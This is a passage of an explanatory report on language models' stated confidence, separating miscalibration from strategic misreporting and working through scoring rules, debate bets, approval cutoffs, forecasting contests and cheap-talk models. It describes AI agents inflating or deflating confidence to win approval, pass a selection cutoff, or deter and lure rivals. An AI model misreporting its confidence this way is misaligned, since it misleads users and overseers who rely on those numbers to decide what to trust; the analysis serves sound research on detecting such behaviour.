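# Strategic misreporting and miscalibration in the confidence statements of language models

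## Two ways a stated confidence can be wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a confidence to an answer, such as 85% sure that it is correct. People act on these numbers, and so does software, which can let the confident answers through and send the doubtful ones to a person or a stronger model. This works only if answers given at 85% are right about 85% of the time, and often they aren't. The usual explanation is that the model has a poor estimate of its own reliability. But the number can also be wrong because an inaccurate number gets the model a better result. For example, a model may be debating an opponent who sees its confidence, or bidding for a task that a client gives only to a confident agent. The number it states in these situations may differ from the one it would state in private.

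From outside the two errors look alike, and they call for different repairs.

### Belief, report and outcome

The outcome of an answer, y, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The report, r, is the confidence number the model states. The belief, q, is the probability the model would give if nothing depended on the number. Researchers can only infer this hypothetical output, and calling it a "belief" implies nothing about inner experience.

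Now take a model that answers many questions of one kind and gets 60% of them right. It believes 70% and says 85%. Its report is 25 points too high, and the excess splits in two:

average of (r − y) = average of (r − q) + average of (q − y)

The first term, 85 − 70 = 15 points, is misreporting, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its belief. The second, 70 − 60 = 10 points, is miscalibration, the gap between its belief and its success rate. Misreporting is strategic when it occurs because of the reward the report brings. Reporting above one's belief is inflation, and reporting below it is deflation.

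The model's belief q cancels out when the two terms are added, so an outside observer who has only the stated confidence r and the success rate y cannot determine q from these two figures alone. Suppose a model states 85% and is right 60% of the time. Those figures fit equally well with a sincere model that believes 85% and is badly miscalibrated, a model that knows its success rate exactly and inflates its report by 25 points, and a model that believes 95% and deflates its report by 10. Collecting more answers would measure the 25-point gap more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from each error. The two errors can also offset each other. For example, a model that believes 70%, succeeds 60% of the time and lowers its report to 60% looks perfectly calibrated despite making both errors. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) draws a similar line for false statements in general, treating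 proof that a statement is wrong and proof of strategic deception as separate evaluation problems.

It is not obvious what should count as q. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations carry well-calibrated information about the models' own accuracy, while the confidence they put into words follows a nearly unrelated direction (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). If q is taken to be the internal signal, r departs from q even when there is nothing to gain. The definition above counts this failure as miscalibration, because the model gives the same poor number with nothing at stake. Either convention is workable, but it would be a mistake to call a gap between an internal signal and a stated number strategic without having varied the reward for the stated number.

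### When the belief itself moves

The split also assumes that q stays fixed while r responds to the payoff. In people, q sometimes changes too. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 competitive debaters at four international tournaments, where organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. After fifteen minutes of preparation, and before anyone had spoken, the debaters gave probabilities for factual statements that would help one side. They also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which did not depend on their own skill. The researchers paid for accuracy under a rule that in theory makes honest reporting the best strategy.

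Debaters arguing for the motion were still about 7 points more favourable to it on the facts than debaters arguing against it, and about 6 points more favourable on the parallel debates. After an hour of hearing the other side, the gaps were about 5 and 8 points respectively. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no statistically significant effect on either measure.

Shading these answers would have cost the debaters money in expectation, so it is more likely that they meant them. This is motivated belief, in which q itself shifts toward what is useful to claim, making the report sincere but biased. The bias may even have helped the debaters, since those whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got higher scores from the judges.

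In the running example, suppose that defending an answer raises the model's belief from 70% to 80%, and its stated confidence is 85%. The total excess is still 25 points, but 20 are now miscalibration and 5 are misreporting. Hiding the number from the opponent would remove only the 5 points of misreporting. The debaters were human, so their behaviour is a reason to look for the same effect in language models, but it isn't evidence that the effect occurs there.

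### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers to which it gives confidence p are correct. To check this, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

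Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. The Brier score is the average of (r − y)² over all answers, without binning, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's belief gives the best expected score.

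Suppose the model in the example answers ten questions. It gets four of the five easier questions right and two of the five harder ones. The table compares its beliefs, a set of inflated reports, and a constant report of 60%.

| Numbers used | Easier five (4 right) | Harder five (2 right) | Average excess | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 90% | 50% | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.210 |
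| Inflated reports | 95% | 75% | 25 points | 0.25 | 0.273 |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 | 0.240 |

The constant has a perfect ECE but doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust, as both *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) point out. The beliefs are less well calibrated but get a better Brier score, because they separate easier questions from harder ones. ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher picks, and it doesn't show the direction of the error, so careful studies report the signed average excess beside it. In a real study the "beliefs" row would be missing, and none of these measures contains q.

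### How researchers ask for confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's stated confidence is to ask for it as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ends each four-option question with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100 and an explanation that 100 means certainty and 25 means a random guess.

A second source is token probabilities. A model picks each next token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution, and a researcher can read off the probability it gave to the answer "C", though many commercial services restrict access to these probabilities. They are also unreliable when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that a model that has just written that the answer should be C will then give C a very high probability,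 even if it was unsure earlier.

Repeated sampling needs no special access. The researcher asks the same question many times and treats the share of matching answers as the confidence. But consistency can also mislead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a small exploratory test in which Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 graduate-level science questions ten times each. Its average agreement with itself was 0.94, but its most common answer was right on 58% of the questions.

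These methods can disagree, and which does better varies. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of seven models, found stated confidence and token probability about equally well calibrated on English knowledge questions. In African languages, stated confidence was clearly worse, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429 for token probability. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better for the three models they could compare. So no method measures q directly. Even a number the model states with no reward attached, which is probably the closest measure, may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge.

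### How well calibrated current models are with nothing at stake

Language models' stated confidence is usually too high, by an amount that varies greatly with the task. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, the newest of them from 2025, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models tended to be underconfident on easy sets, and their overconfidence grew on hard ones.

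One of the six sets isolates this hard-easy effect. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached, then gives the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the actual age. US life tables supply the true probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for a margin of one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of twenty years, when it was 92.0%. Models built to reason at length before answering did much better on this set than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

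If stated confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even without any motive to misreport. Overconfidence on a hard task therefore does not by itself show that a model is bluffing.

The best models of early 2026 did fairly well on one small test. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse, including the recent Gemini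 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

Results for later models vary. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. On the same test, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean items and mildly overconfident where the evidence was buried. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by 20 points on average, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated by more than 10. Timing may partly explain the difference, because Opus 5 gave its estimate in a separate turn from the work and the other two gave theirs in the same turn. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either gave no indication of which of the model's answers were right or tended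 to be higher for wrong answers.

Calibration errors are largest on questions near the limit of models' abilities. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 expert questions chosen because earlier models could not answer them. The top entry gets 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points. The errors listed for the top ten entries range from 20 to 57 points.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its predicted success rate averaged 61.7%, but its actual success rate was 10.3%. Choosing the problems this way probably widens the gap, because a model that relies on its own noisy estimates will tend to pick problems where it has overestimated its chances.

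A model with nothing at stake when it is asked for its confidence may still have been shaped by incentives in training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests used to develop models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing, so a model optimised for such tests learns to guess. Their argument concerns answering rather than numerical confidence, but it shows how a past incentive could leave a habit of sounding sure. Whether that habit counts as strategic is partly a matter of definition. This report treats it as miscalibration if it stays the same regardless of how the stated confidence is now rewarded.

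### What recalibration can repair

A user can correct a stable error in stated confidence without knowing its cause. If answers stated at 85% have been right 60% of the time, the user can read 85 as 60. Temperature scaling, one of the standard methods, refines this correction by rescaling a model's confidence by a factor fitted on questions with known answers. As long as the conditions hold, the correction works whether the model misjudged its accuracy or strategically overstated its confidence.

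A user's correction for overstated confidence can fail when the model's payoff changes, even if its knowledge does not. Suppose the user has learned to subtract 25 points and the true rate is still 60%. In a setting where the model gains nothing from the confidence it states, it says 70% and the user adjusts this to 45%, which is 15 points too low. If a confident report instead becomes more valuable, the model says 95% and the user adjusts this to 70%, which is 10 points too high. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) accordingly treats confidence reports to a client who may delegate work as a strategic problem rather than a calibration one.

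Ordinary miscalibration can also change between settings. Self-assessment gets worse on unfamiliar material, and the hard-easy effect alone would make a correction fitted on easy questions inaccurate on difficult ones. If the questions differ between two settings, a change in the confidence gap is therefore weak evidence of strategic misreporting. A more informative comparison changes the payoff while keeping the questions and, as far as possible, the model's beliefs the same.

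## When the truthful number is the best number to state

Under some payoff rules, a model maximises its expected payoff only by stating its true belief. Under others, including some that look fair, it does better by stating a different number. The calculations below assume an agent that knows its own belief q and maximises its expected payoff. Only experiments can show whether language models behave this way, but the calculations give the direction and size of the shift from q to look for.

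### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

With a belief q and a report r, a model scored by the Brier rule pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if its answer is right and r² if it is wrong. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not contain r, so the model cannot change it. The term (r − q)² is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so only stating the belief gives the lowest expected penalty. With a belief of 60%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24 and a report of 80% has one of 0.28. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 exaggeration, and in general, misreporting by d adds d² to the expected penalty.

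The Brier score is therefore strictly proper as *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) defines the term, meaning that any report other than one's belief has a lower expected score.

Some sensible-looking penalties fail this test. One is the distance between the report and the outcome, without the square. A model that believes 60% then has an expected penalty of 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r, which simplifies to 0.6 − 0.2r. This falls as r rises, so the best report is 100%, with an expected penalty of 0.40 against 0.48 for the honest 60%. With squaring, each further point of exaggeration adds more to the expected penalty than the one before, and the expected penalty is lowest when r is exactly q.

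The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, all of which share a geometric structure. Suppose the curve G(q) gives the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q. A forecaster who believes q but states r has an expected score equal to the height at q of the line tangent to the curve at r. If the curve is strictly convex (bending upward everywhere), it lies above each tangent line except at the point of contact, so an honest report always has the highest expected score. For the Brier score, with the penalty counted as a negative score, G(q) = −q(1 − q). Another common choice is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It punishes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does.

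Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a reward that does not depend on the report r, does not change which report is best. But Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show that adding any reward that varies with r makes the score no longer strictly proper. Such rewards are hard to avoid in practice, because people usually ask for a confidence number in order to act on it.

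### Betting tokens on a win

Betting can encourage a debater to state its confidence honestly, because overstating its chances means it stands to lose more, but whether this works depends on the stakes. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had language models debate each other and bet between 0 and 100 on their own victory. Another model then judged whether each bet matched the debater's private reasoning. According to the judging model's prompt, each debater starts with 100 tokens, and the winner receives both bets.

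The wording leaves open what the winner gains. Call the debater's bet r and its opponent's bet s, both in tokens, and suppose the debater cannot influence s. If receiving "the amount it bet" just means getting its own stake back, the winner's net gain is s, and the expected payoff is

qs − (1 − q)r

Unless a debater is certain to win, every token they stake lowers their expected payoff. A larger bet adds to the possible loss without increasing the possible gain, which is the opponent's stake. The best bet is therefore zero, however strong the debater's case.

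If the winner instead gains an amount equal to its own stake on top of the opponent's, the expected payoff is

q(r + s) − (1 − q)r = qs + (2q − 1)r

Each token staked now has an expected gain of 2q − 1 tokens. This is positive when the belief q is above 50%, so the best bet is 100, and negative when q is below 50%, so the best bet is 0. At exactly 50%, every bet is equally good. This version also needs someone to supply extra tokens, because the loser's stake covers only part of the winner's gain.

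The table gives the expected gain of a debater that believes it has a 60% chance of winning, against an opponent that bets 70.

| Debater's bet | Winner nets the opponent's stake only | Winner nets both amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 tokens | 42 tokens |
| 60 | 18 tokens | 54 tokens |
| 100 | 2 tokens | 62 tokens |

Betting 60 on a 60% chance is never the best choice. Yet the same prompt instructs the judging model to assume that rational bets roughly match the probability of winning. If a debater believed it had a 60% chance, read the rules as paying both amounts, and bet 100, it would be playing well, but the judging model would mark it down for overbetting.

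It is unclear how far this affected the debaters. Prasad and Nguyen print the token rule in the judging model's prompt but not in the debaters' prompts, although they report asking debaters to think of their bets as dollar amounts. At least one model did reason about the payoff. Debating a copy of itself, it wrote that its opponent would surely bet high too, so it should bet the maximum "to get the max dividend". In the formulas above, a high bet by the opponent makes winning more valuable but doesn't change the best bet, because s appears only in the term qs. The model's argument would hold if the two copies always bet the same amount. With r = s, the version that pays both amounts is worth (3q − 1)r, so the maximum bet is best for any belief above one third.

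If each debater had received 100 tokens minus 100 times the Brier penalty on its stated chance of winning, its best strategy would have been to state the chance it believed it had. Without such a rule, a high bet in a token game is ambiguous even if the debater fully understands the stakes, since a debater that thinks its chance of winning is 55% and one that thinks it is 95% can both bet 100.

### A prize for reaching a cutoff

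Even a proper score can fail when the number also decides something the model has a stake in. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a coordinator that collects contributions from several AI agents and passes on only those with the highest stated confidence. An agent receives a benefit b if the coordinator selects it, plus a Brier-type score multiplied by a weight η. Suppose the agent would miss selection by stating its belief q but would get in by stating q + d. Exaggerating earns it b and costs it ηd², so it profits whenever

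b > ηd²

With a belief of 60%, a cutoff of 80% and a weight of 1, exaggerating to 80% worsens the expected score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any selection benefit above 0.04 makes it worthwhile.

A heavier penalty reduces exaggeration but cannot eliminate it. To reach the cutoff, the agent will exaggerate by any amount up to the square root of b/η, where b is the benefit of being selected and η is the weight of the penalty. With b = 0.1, that limit is about 32 points at a weight of 1, 10 points at a weight of 10 and 3 points at a weight of 100. Zhou and colleagues prove that for every finite weight, some agents are close enough to the cutoff to profit from exaggerating, because they gain the full benefit once selected, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero.

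The calculation also implies that reports should cluster at the cutoff, with a gap just below it. An agent has no reason to exaggerate beyond the cutoff, since that increases the penalty without adding any benefit. With a cutoff of 80%, a benefit of 0.09 and a weight of 1, agents with beliefs between 50% and 80% all state 80%. Agents below 50% report honestly because the penalty for stating 80% would exceed the benefit, and agents above 80% report honestly because they already meet the cutoff. If the beliefs between 50% and 80% are accurate and evenly spread, the answers these agents state at 80% will be right only 65% of the time.

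If the cutoff were raised to 90%, agents with beliefs between 60% and 90% would all state 90%. A coordinator that knew the benefit and the weight could still select the right agents by setting the cutoff 30 points above the standard it wanted, as long as the cutoff did not exceed 100%. But it could no longer tell a 60% belief from an 89% one. When places are limited, the cutoff depends on what the other agents state, so no one can set it in advance.

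Lovén and colleagues find the same inequality for a single agent that needs approval before it acts, such as a coding agent that must state its confidence before committing a change. The agent inflates its report whenever w_A × R exceeds w_C × d², where w_A is the weight on acting without further permission, R is the reward for the task, and w_C is the weight on the calibration score.

Economists and computer scientists studied this conflict well before language models. According to Lovén and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when forecasts drive a decision, no combination of scoring rule and decision rule makes honesty strictly best. Chen and colleagues later found a way around this, in which the decision maker chooses partly at random, gives every option some chance of being chosen, and corrects the scores for those chances. Zhou and colleagues credit Boutilier (2011)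 with another remedy, an offsetting payment that cancels the forecaster's stake in the decision.

### When approval rises gradually

Many decisions have no sharp cutoff that the agent can see. A client may simply be more likely to approve a proposal as the stated confidence rises, or the agent may be unsure where the cutoff lies. Let g(r) be the chance of approval at a report of r. The agent's expected payoff, leaving out terms it cannot affect, is

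−w_C(r − q)² + w_A × R × g(r)

The best report is where one more point of confidence gains as much in approval as it loses in accuracy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = q + (w_A / 2w_C) × R × g′(r)

where g′ is the slope of the approval curve. This is the core of what Lovén and colleagues call the Behavioral Perturbation Lemma. The inflation scales with w_A/(2w_C), half the ratio of the two weights, and it is larger where approval responds more steeply to the report.

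Suppose the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, so that the slope is 1, and let R = 1, w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.2. An agent that believes 60% should then state 70%. Doubling the weight on calibration lowers the best report to 65%, but no finite weight lowers it to 60%. If approval became less likely as stated confidence rose, the slope would be negative and the same formula would put the best report below the agent's belief.

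Under a sharp approval cutoff, most agents report honestly and a few exaggerate a great deal, whereas under a gradual rule every agent on the sloping part of the curve exaggerates somewhat. Weak incentives also matter more at a cutoff, where the largest exaggeration that benefits an agent grows with the square root of the ratio of the weights. With R = 1, a ratio of 0.01 makes up to 10 points of exaggeration worthwhile at a cutoff, but only half a point on a gradual slope of 1.

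The scoring rule affects which agents inflate most. Under the Brier score, a given slope produces the same inflation at every belief. Under the logarithmic score, inflation for a given slope is proportional to q(1 − q), so agents near 50% inflate much more than agents near 0% or 100%. These formulas are approximations for small incentives. If the approval curve rises steeply at some higher report, a strong enough incentive makes the best report jump to that rise, much as it would jump to a cutoff.

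Lovén and colleagues prove that the overseer's best approval rule is a sharp cutoff, as long as the incentive is not so strong that reports pile up at 100%. A rule under which approval rises linearly with reported confidence does worse. The rule that screens agents best therefore gives some of them a reason to exaggerate.

Detecting exaggerated confidence takes many answers, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation. For answers stated at one confidence level, Lovén and colleagues' bound implies that about 600 are enough to detect a 10-point inflation with a 5% risk of error in each direction, and about 2,400 for a 5-point one. These figures are optimistic because the agent in their analysis knows its chance of success exactly, whereas a real model's gap between stated confidence and accuracy may be partly or wholly miscalibration.

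None of this requires the model to calculate deliberately. Lovén and colleagues present their analysis as a description of the pressure training exerts. If training rewards both calibration and approval, under fairly general conditions it pushes reported confidence above the calibrated value, whether or not the model has explicit access to its own chance of success.

### Contests between forecasters

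A contest creates an incentive to misreport even though accuracy alone decides the winner. Suppose two models forecast the same event, and the one with the better Brier score takes the whole prize. One estimates a 60% chance and can see its rival's forecast of 70%. Stating 60% gives it a 40% chance of winning by its own estimate, because it beats its rival only if the event doesn't happen. Stating 71% raises that chance to 60%, because it then wins if the event happens.

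By this model's own estimate, the rival's forecast is worse, with an expected penalty of 0.25 against 0.24 for an honest 60%. The honest forecast still loses to it three times in five, and the prize goes to the forecast with the lower penalty, whatever the margin. Honesty is safe only when the honest number is already on the side of the rival's number that is more likely to win, as 60% would have been if the rival had stated 55%.

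If the rival can respond, the two may keep raising their numbers above each other's. Suppose both believe the event is 60% likely, both care only about winning, and a coin toss decides ties. Once both state 100%, neither gains by lowering its number, because the lower number wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe is 40% likely, while a tie gives each a 50% chance of winning.

Most forecasters also care about accuracy for its own sake, or receive some payment for it. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that a forecaster who values both its proper score and doing better than a competitor should typically exaggerate toward zero or one. In the example, moving from 60% to 71% lowers the expected score by 0.0121 and raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the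 prize is worth more than about 0.06 on the same scale. Against a rival at 95%, the model would have to state 96%, and the prize would need to be worth about 0.65. An extremely confident rival may therefore lead to less exaggeration than a moderately confident one.

People do respond to this incentive. Witkowski and colleagues cite the 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to predict the results of the US college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, explained that he had modeled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

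Witkowski and colleagues prove that a winner-take-all contest that picks its winner without any element of chance cannot make honesty strictly the best policy in every situation, whatever scoring rule it uses. Such a contest has only a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many reports to choose from, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one. Competition can still keep honesty optimal if each forecaster is paid its own proper score minus the average score of the others, because the amount subtracted does not depend on the forecaster's own report. Drawing the winner by a suitably weighted lottery can also do this.

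The example depends on the model seeing its rival's number. When the numbers are private, the model has to guess its rival's number, and its chance of winning changes gradually with its own report, much as approval did above. Hiding the numbers therefore makes the incentive to misreport less precise but doesn't remove it. An experiment that compares private with public bets may still have some strategic misreporting in both conditions.

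### When people learn how the score works

A proper scoring rule can still fail to produce honest reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told each student the chance, for example eight in ten, that the red urn had been picked from a pair, and asked the student to report it. Experimenters usually don't know what a participant believes, but here anyone who understood the task should have repeated the number.

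The students could win $8 under the binarized scoring rule, which turns a Brier-type score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. A student who stated a probability r that the urn was red won with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if it was red and 1 − r² if it was blue. This rule addresses an older objection to the Brier score, that when the score determines how much money people receive, those who dislike risk may shade their reports toward 50% to even out the payment. With a fixed prize, anyone who wants the $8 should want the best chance of getting it.

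All the students read that honest reporting would maximise their chance of winning. Among those who also saw the exact chances attached to each possible report, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% among those who did not. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each report lowered the rate only to 32.5%. In another version, students learned the chances through feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

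When the true chance was not 50%, students who saw the figures erred toward 50% in 28.3% of their reports and toward the nearer extreme in 17.2%. Danz and colleagues found no sign that risk aversion explained this. The payoffs make a cautious report tempting. With a true chance of 80%, stating 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This looks like a good trade to anyone who overlooks that red is four times as likely. The overall chance of winning drops only from 84% to 83%, which is the d² loss again and is easy to ignore.

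The problem extends beyond this rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

These results come from people, and language models may handle the arithmetic better or worse. They still matter for experiments on models because a proper score is the obvious choice for an honest baseline. If a model is shown the full payoff formula and its stated confidence moves toward 50%, the explanation of the formula could be the cause, rather than a change in belief. An experimenter can check this by adding a condition in which the model is told only that honest reporting gives the best payoff, the approach that worked better with the students.

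## What a visible number can do to an opponent

A debater gains from showing high confidence if its opponent then gives up, bets less, or prepares less because the contest looks lost. A judge who sees the number may also be more easily persuaded by a debater that seems sure. If nobody reacts, exaggerating confidence brings no benefit and may reduce the debater's reward for accuracy.

A debater can sometimes gain by understating its confidence. In the token bets described earlier, the expected payoff contained the term qs, the debater's chance of winning times its opponent's stake. If the opponent sees the debater's bet before choosing its own, the debater wants that bet to draw as large a stake as possible. A bet of 95 that scares the opponent into betting 10 therefore works against the debater, unless it also makes the opponent argue worse and so raises q.

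### Deterring a rival and luring one in

*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* simulates contests between agents and distinguishes two kinds of deception. Bluffing is when a weak agent poses as strong to frighten rivals away, and seduction is when a strong agent poses as weak to draw weaker ones into contests they can't win.

Which of them pays depends on what the sender of the signal earns in each case. Suppose it earns O if the rival stays out, W if the rival enters and loses, and L if the rival enters and wins. If the sender's chance of winning is p, then

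gain from keeping the rival out = O − [pW + (1 − p)L]

The sender has a reason to inflate its confidence when this is positive and to deflate it when this is negative. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) designed an experiment to test both cases in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*. In groups of four, 464 participants, nearly all undergraduates in Amsterdam, solved reasoning puzzles and stated their chance of being in their group's top two. A Brier-type rule paid them up to €10 for the accuracy of that estimate. In the versions below, a rival saw the sender's number and then decided whether to compete with the sender on puzzle scores. The researchers called the second version hustling, but the article published in 2018 under the same title calls it luring.

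| Version | Rival stays out | Rival enters, sender wins | Rival enters, sender loses | Sender's gain from keeping the rival out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | €10 | €10 | €0 | 10(1 − p) |
| Luring | €10 | €25 | €15 | −(5 + 10p) |

Weak senders stand to gain the most from deterring rivals, and strong senders from luring them in. The accuracy payment does little to discourage either. A sender who is 60% confident loses €0.40 in expected accuracy pay by stating 80%. If the sender has an even chance of beating the rival, keeping the rival out is worth €5, so exaggerating raises the sender's expected earnings if it increases the chance that the rival stays out by more than 8 percentage points.

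Rivals responded to the sender's number. In the main deterrence version, where staying out paid €5.50, 23 of the 25 rivals whose own confidence was at least as high as the sender's number chose to compete, compared with 4 of the 23 whose confidence was lower. In the luring version, 28 of 32 and 5 of 16 competed, respectively. When staying out paid only €3.50, 28 of 30 rivals competed, so the sender's number could have deterred at most two of them.

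The senders responded too, but not quite as the theory predicts. In the baseline, where stated confidence was hidden and the contest was compulsory, men stated 65% on average. The table shows men's average confidence when the rival had a choice. The receivers are the rivals, whose own stated confidence nobody else saw.

| Version | Male senders (number shown) | Male receivers (number hidden) |
|---|---|---|
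| Deterrence | 73% | 76% |
| Luring | 53% | 65% |

The drop under luring looks strategic, because only the senders, whose numbers could influence someone, lowered them. The rise under deterrence is harder to interpret, because receivers raised their numbers just as much even though they could not deter anyone. Charness and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from everyday competition, where looking confident often helps. Without the receivers for comparison, the whole 8-point rise among male senders would have looked like an attempt to deter.

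Women's numbers did not change significantly when they had reason to deter an opponent. When they had reason to lure one, women stated 51%, about 10 points below their baseline, though the evidence for this drop is weaker (p = 0.075). Both sexes shifted their numbers much less than would have been profitable. Charness and colleagues calculated that a sender whose true belief was 60% should have stated about 80% to deter and 20% to lure.

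### When talk costs nothing

Those senders gave up some of their pay for accuracy when they misreported. In cheap talk, senders face no such penalty, and the listener cannot check the message. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed how much information such messages can still convey. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model and uses it to test language models.

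The sender sees a number ω, such as the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener hears the sender's message and chooses an action a. The listener wants a to equal ω, while the sender wants it to equal ω + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between a and the value it wants.

If b is zero, the sender can state ω. If b is 0.12, a sender that sees 0.50 wants an action of 0.62, so it tells a trusting listener 0.62. A listener who expects this subtracts 0.12, which gives the sender a reason to say 0.74, and so on. No code that reveals ω exactly is stable, because the sender always prefers the message for a slightly higher number.

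A coarse code can be stable. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at t. The listener responds with the middle of the interval, t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". A sender exactly at the boundary must like both responses equally, so its ideal, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.12 the boundary is 0.26, and the messages "low" and "high" lead to actions of 0.13 and 0.63. A sender that sees 0.20 would like an action of 0.32. It truthfully says "low", because 0.13 is closer to 0.32 than 0.63 is. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but saying "high" would raise the action too far.

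When there are more messages, the same condition holds at every boundary and makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, so high messages are vaguer than low ones. A code with N intervals fits between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. This allows up to seven intervals at a bias of 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. From 0.25 upward there is only one interval, so the message conveys nothing, which economists call babbling. Babbling is also possible at any smaller bias, since a sender has no reason to be informative if the listener ignores the message.

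The sender doesn't benefit from its bias in any of these equilibria. The listener allows for the bias, so the action is right on average, and the vagueness hurts the sender as well as the listener. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's expected loss is 0.050, compared with 0.014 if it could commit to telling the truth.

Honest claims are harder to sustain in a contest than in this model. A debater that wants to intimidate its opponent wants to seem as strong as possible whatever its real strength, so no exaggeration is too large for its purpose. If lying carries no penalty, an opponent who understands this should ignore the debater's claims. A penalty makes the claims somewhat informative. In a simplified model with only weak and strong players, Charness and colleagues show that everyone tells the truth if the penalty is large enough. If it is small, as in their deterrence game, weak players bluff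 only some of the time, because a claim of strength would no longer keep strong rivals out if they always bluffed.

### Language models in the sender's role

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the sender's role to four models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each time, the model saw the number ω, its bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. The researchers used 200 values of ω, five biases (including zero) and three sets of instructions. One set only stated the payoff rule, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and the third stressed honesty. The models wrote 12,000 messages in total, about 98% of which contained a number.

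The models reported ω almost exactly when they had no bias and approximately ω + b when they had one. The table gives the best-fitting line for the four models together. It also gives the share of the information about ω that a listener could recover from the messages, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and the share in the most informative equilibrium for comparison.

| Bias | Fitted report | Information recovered | Most informative equilibrium |
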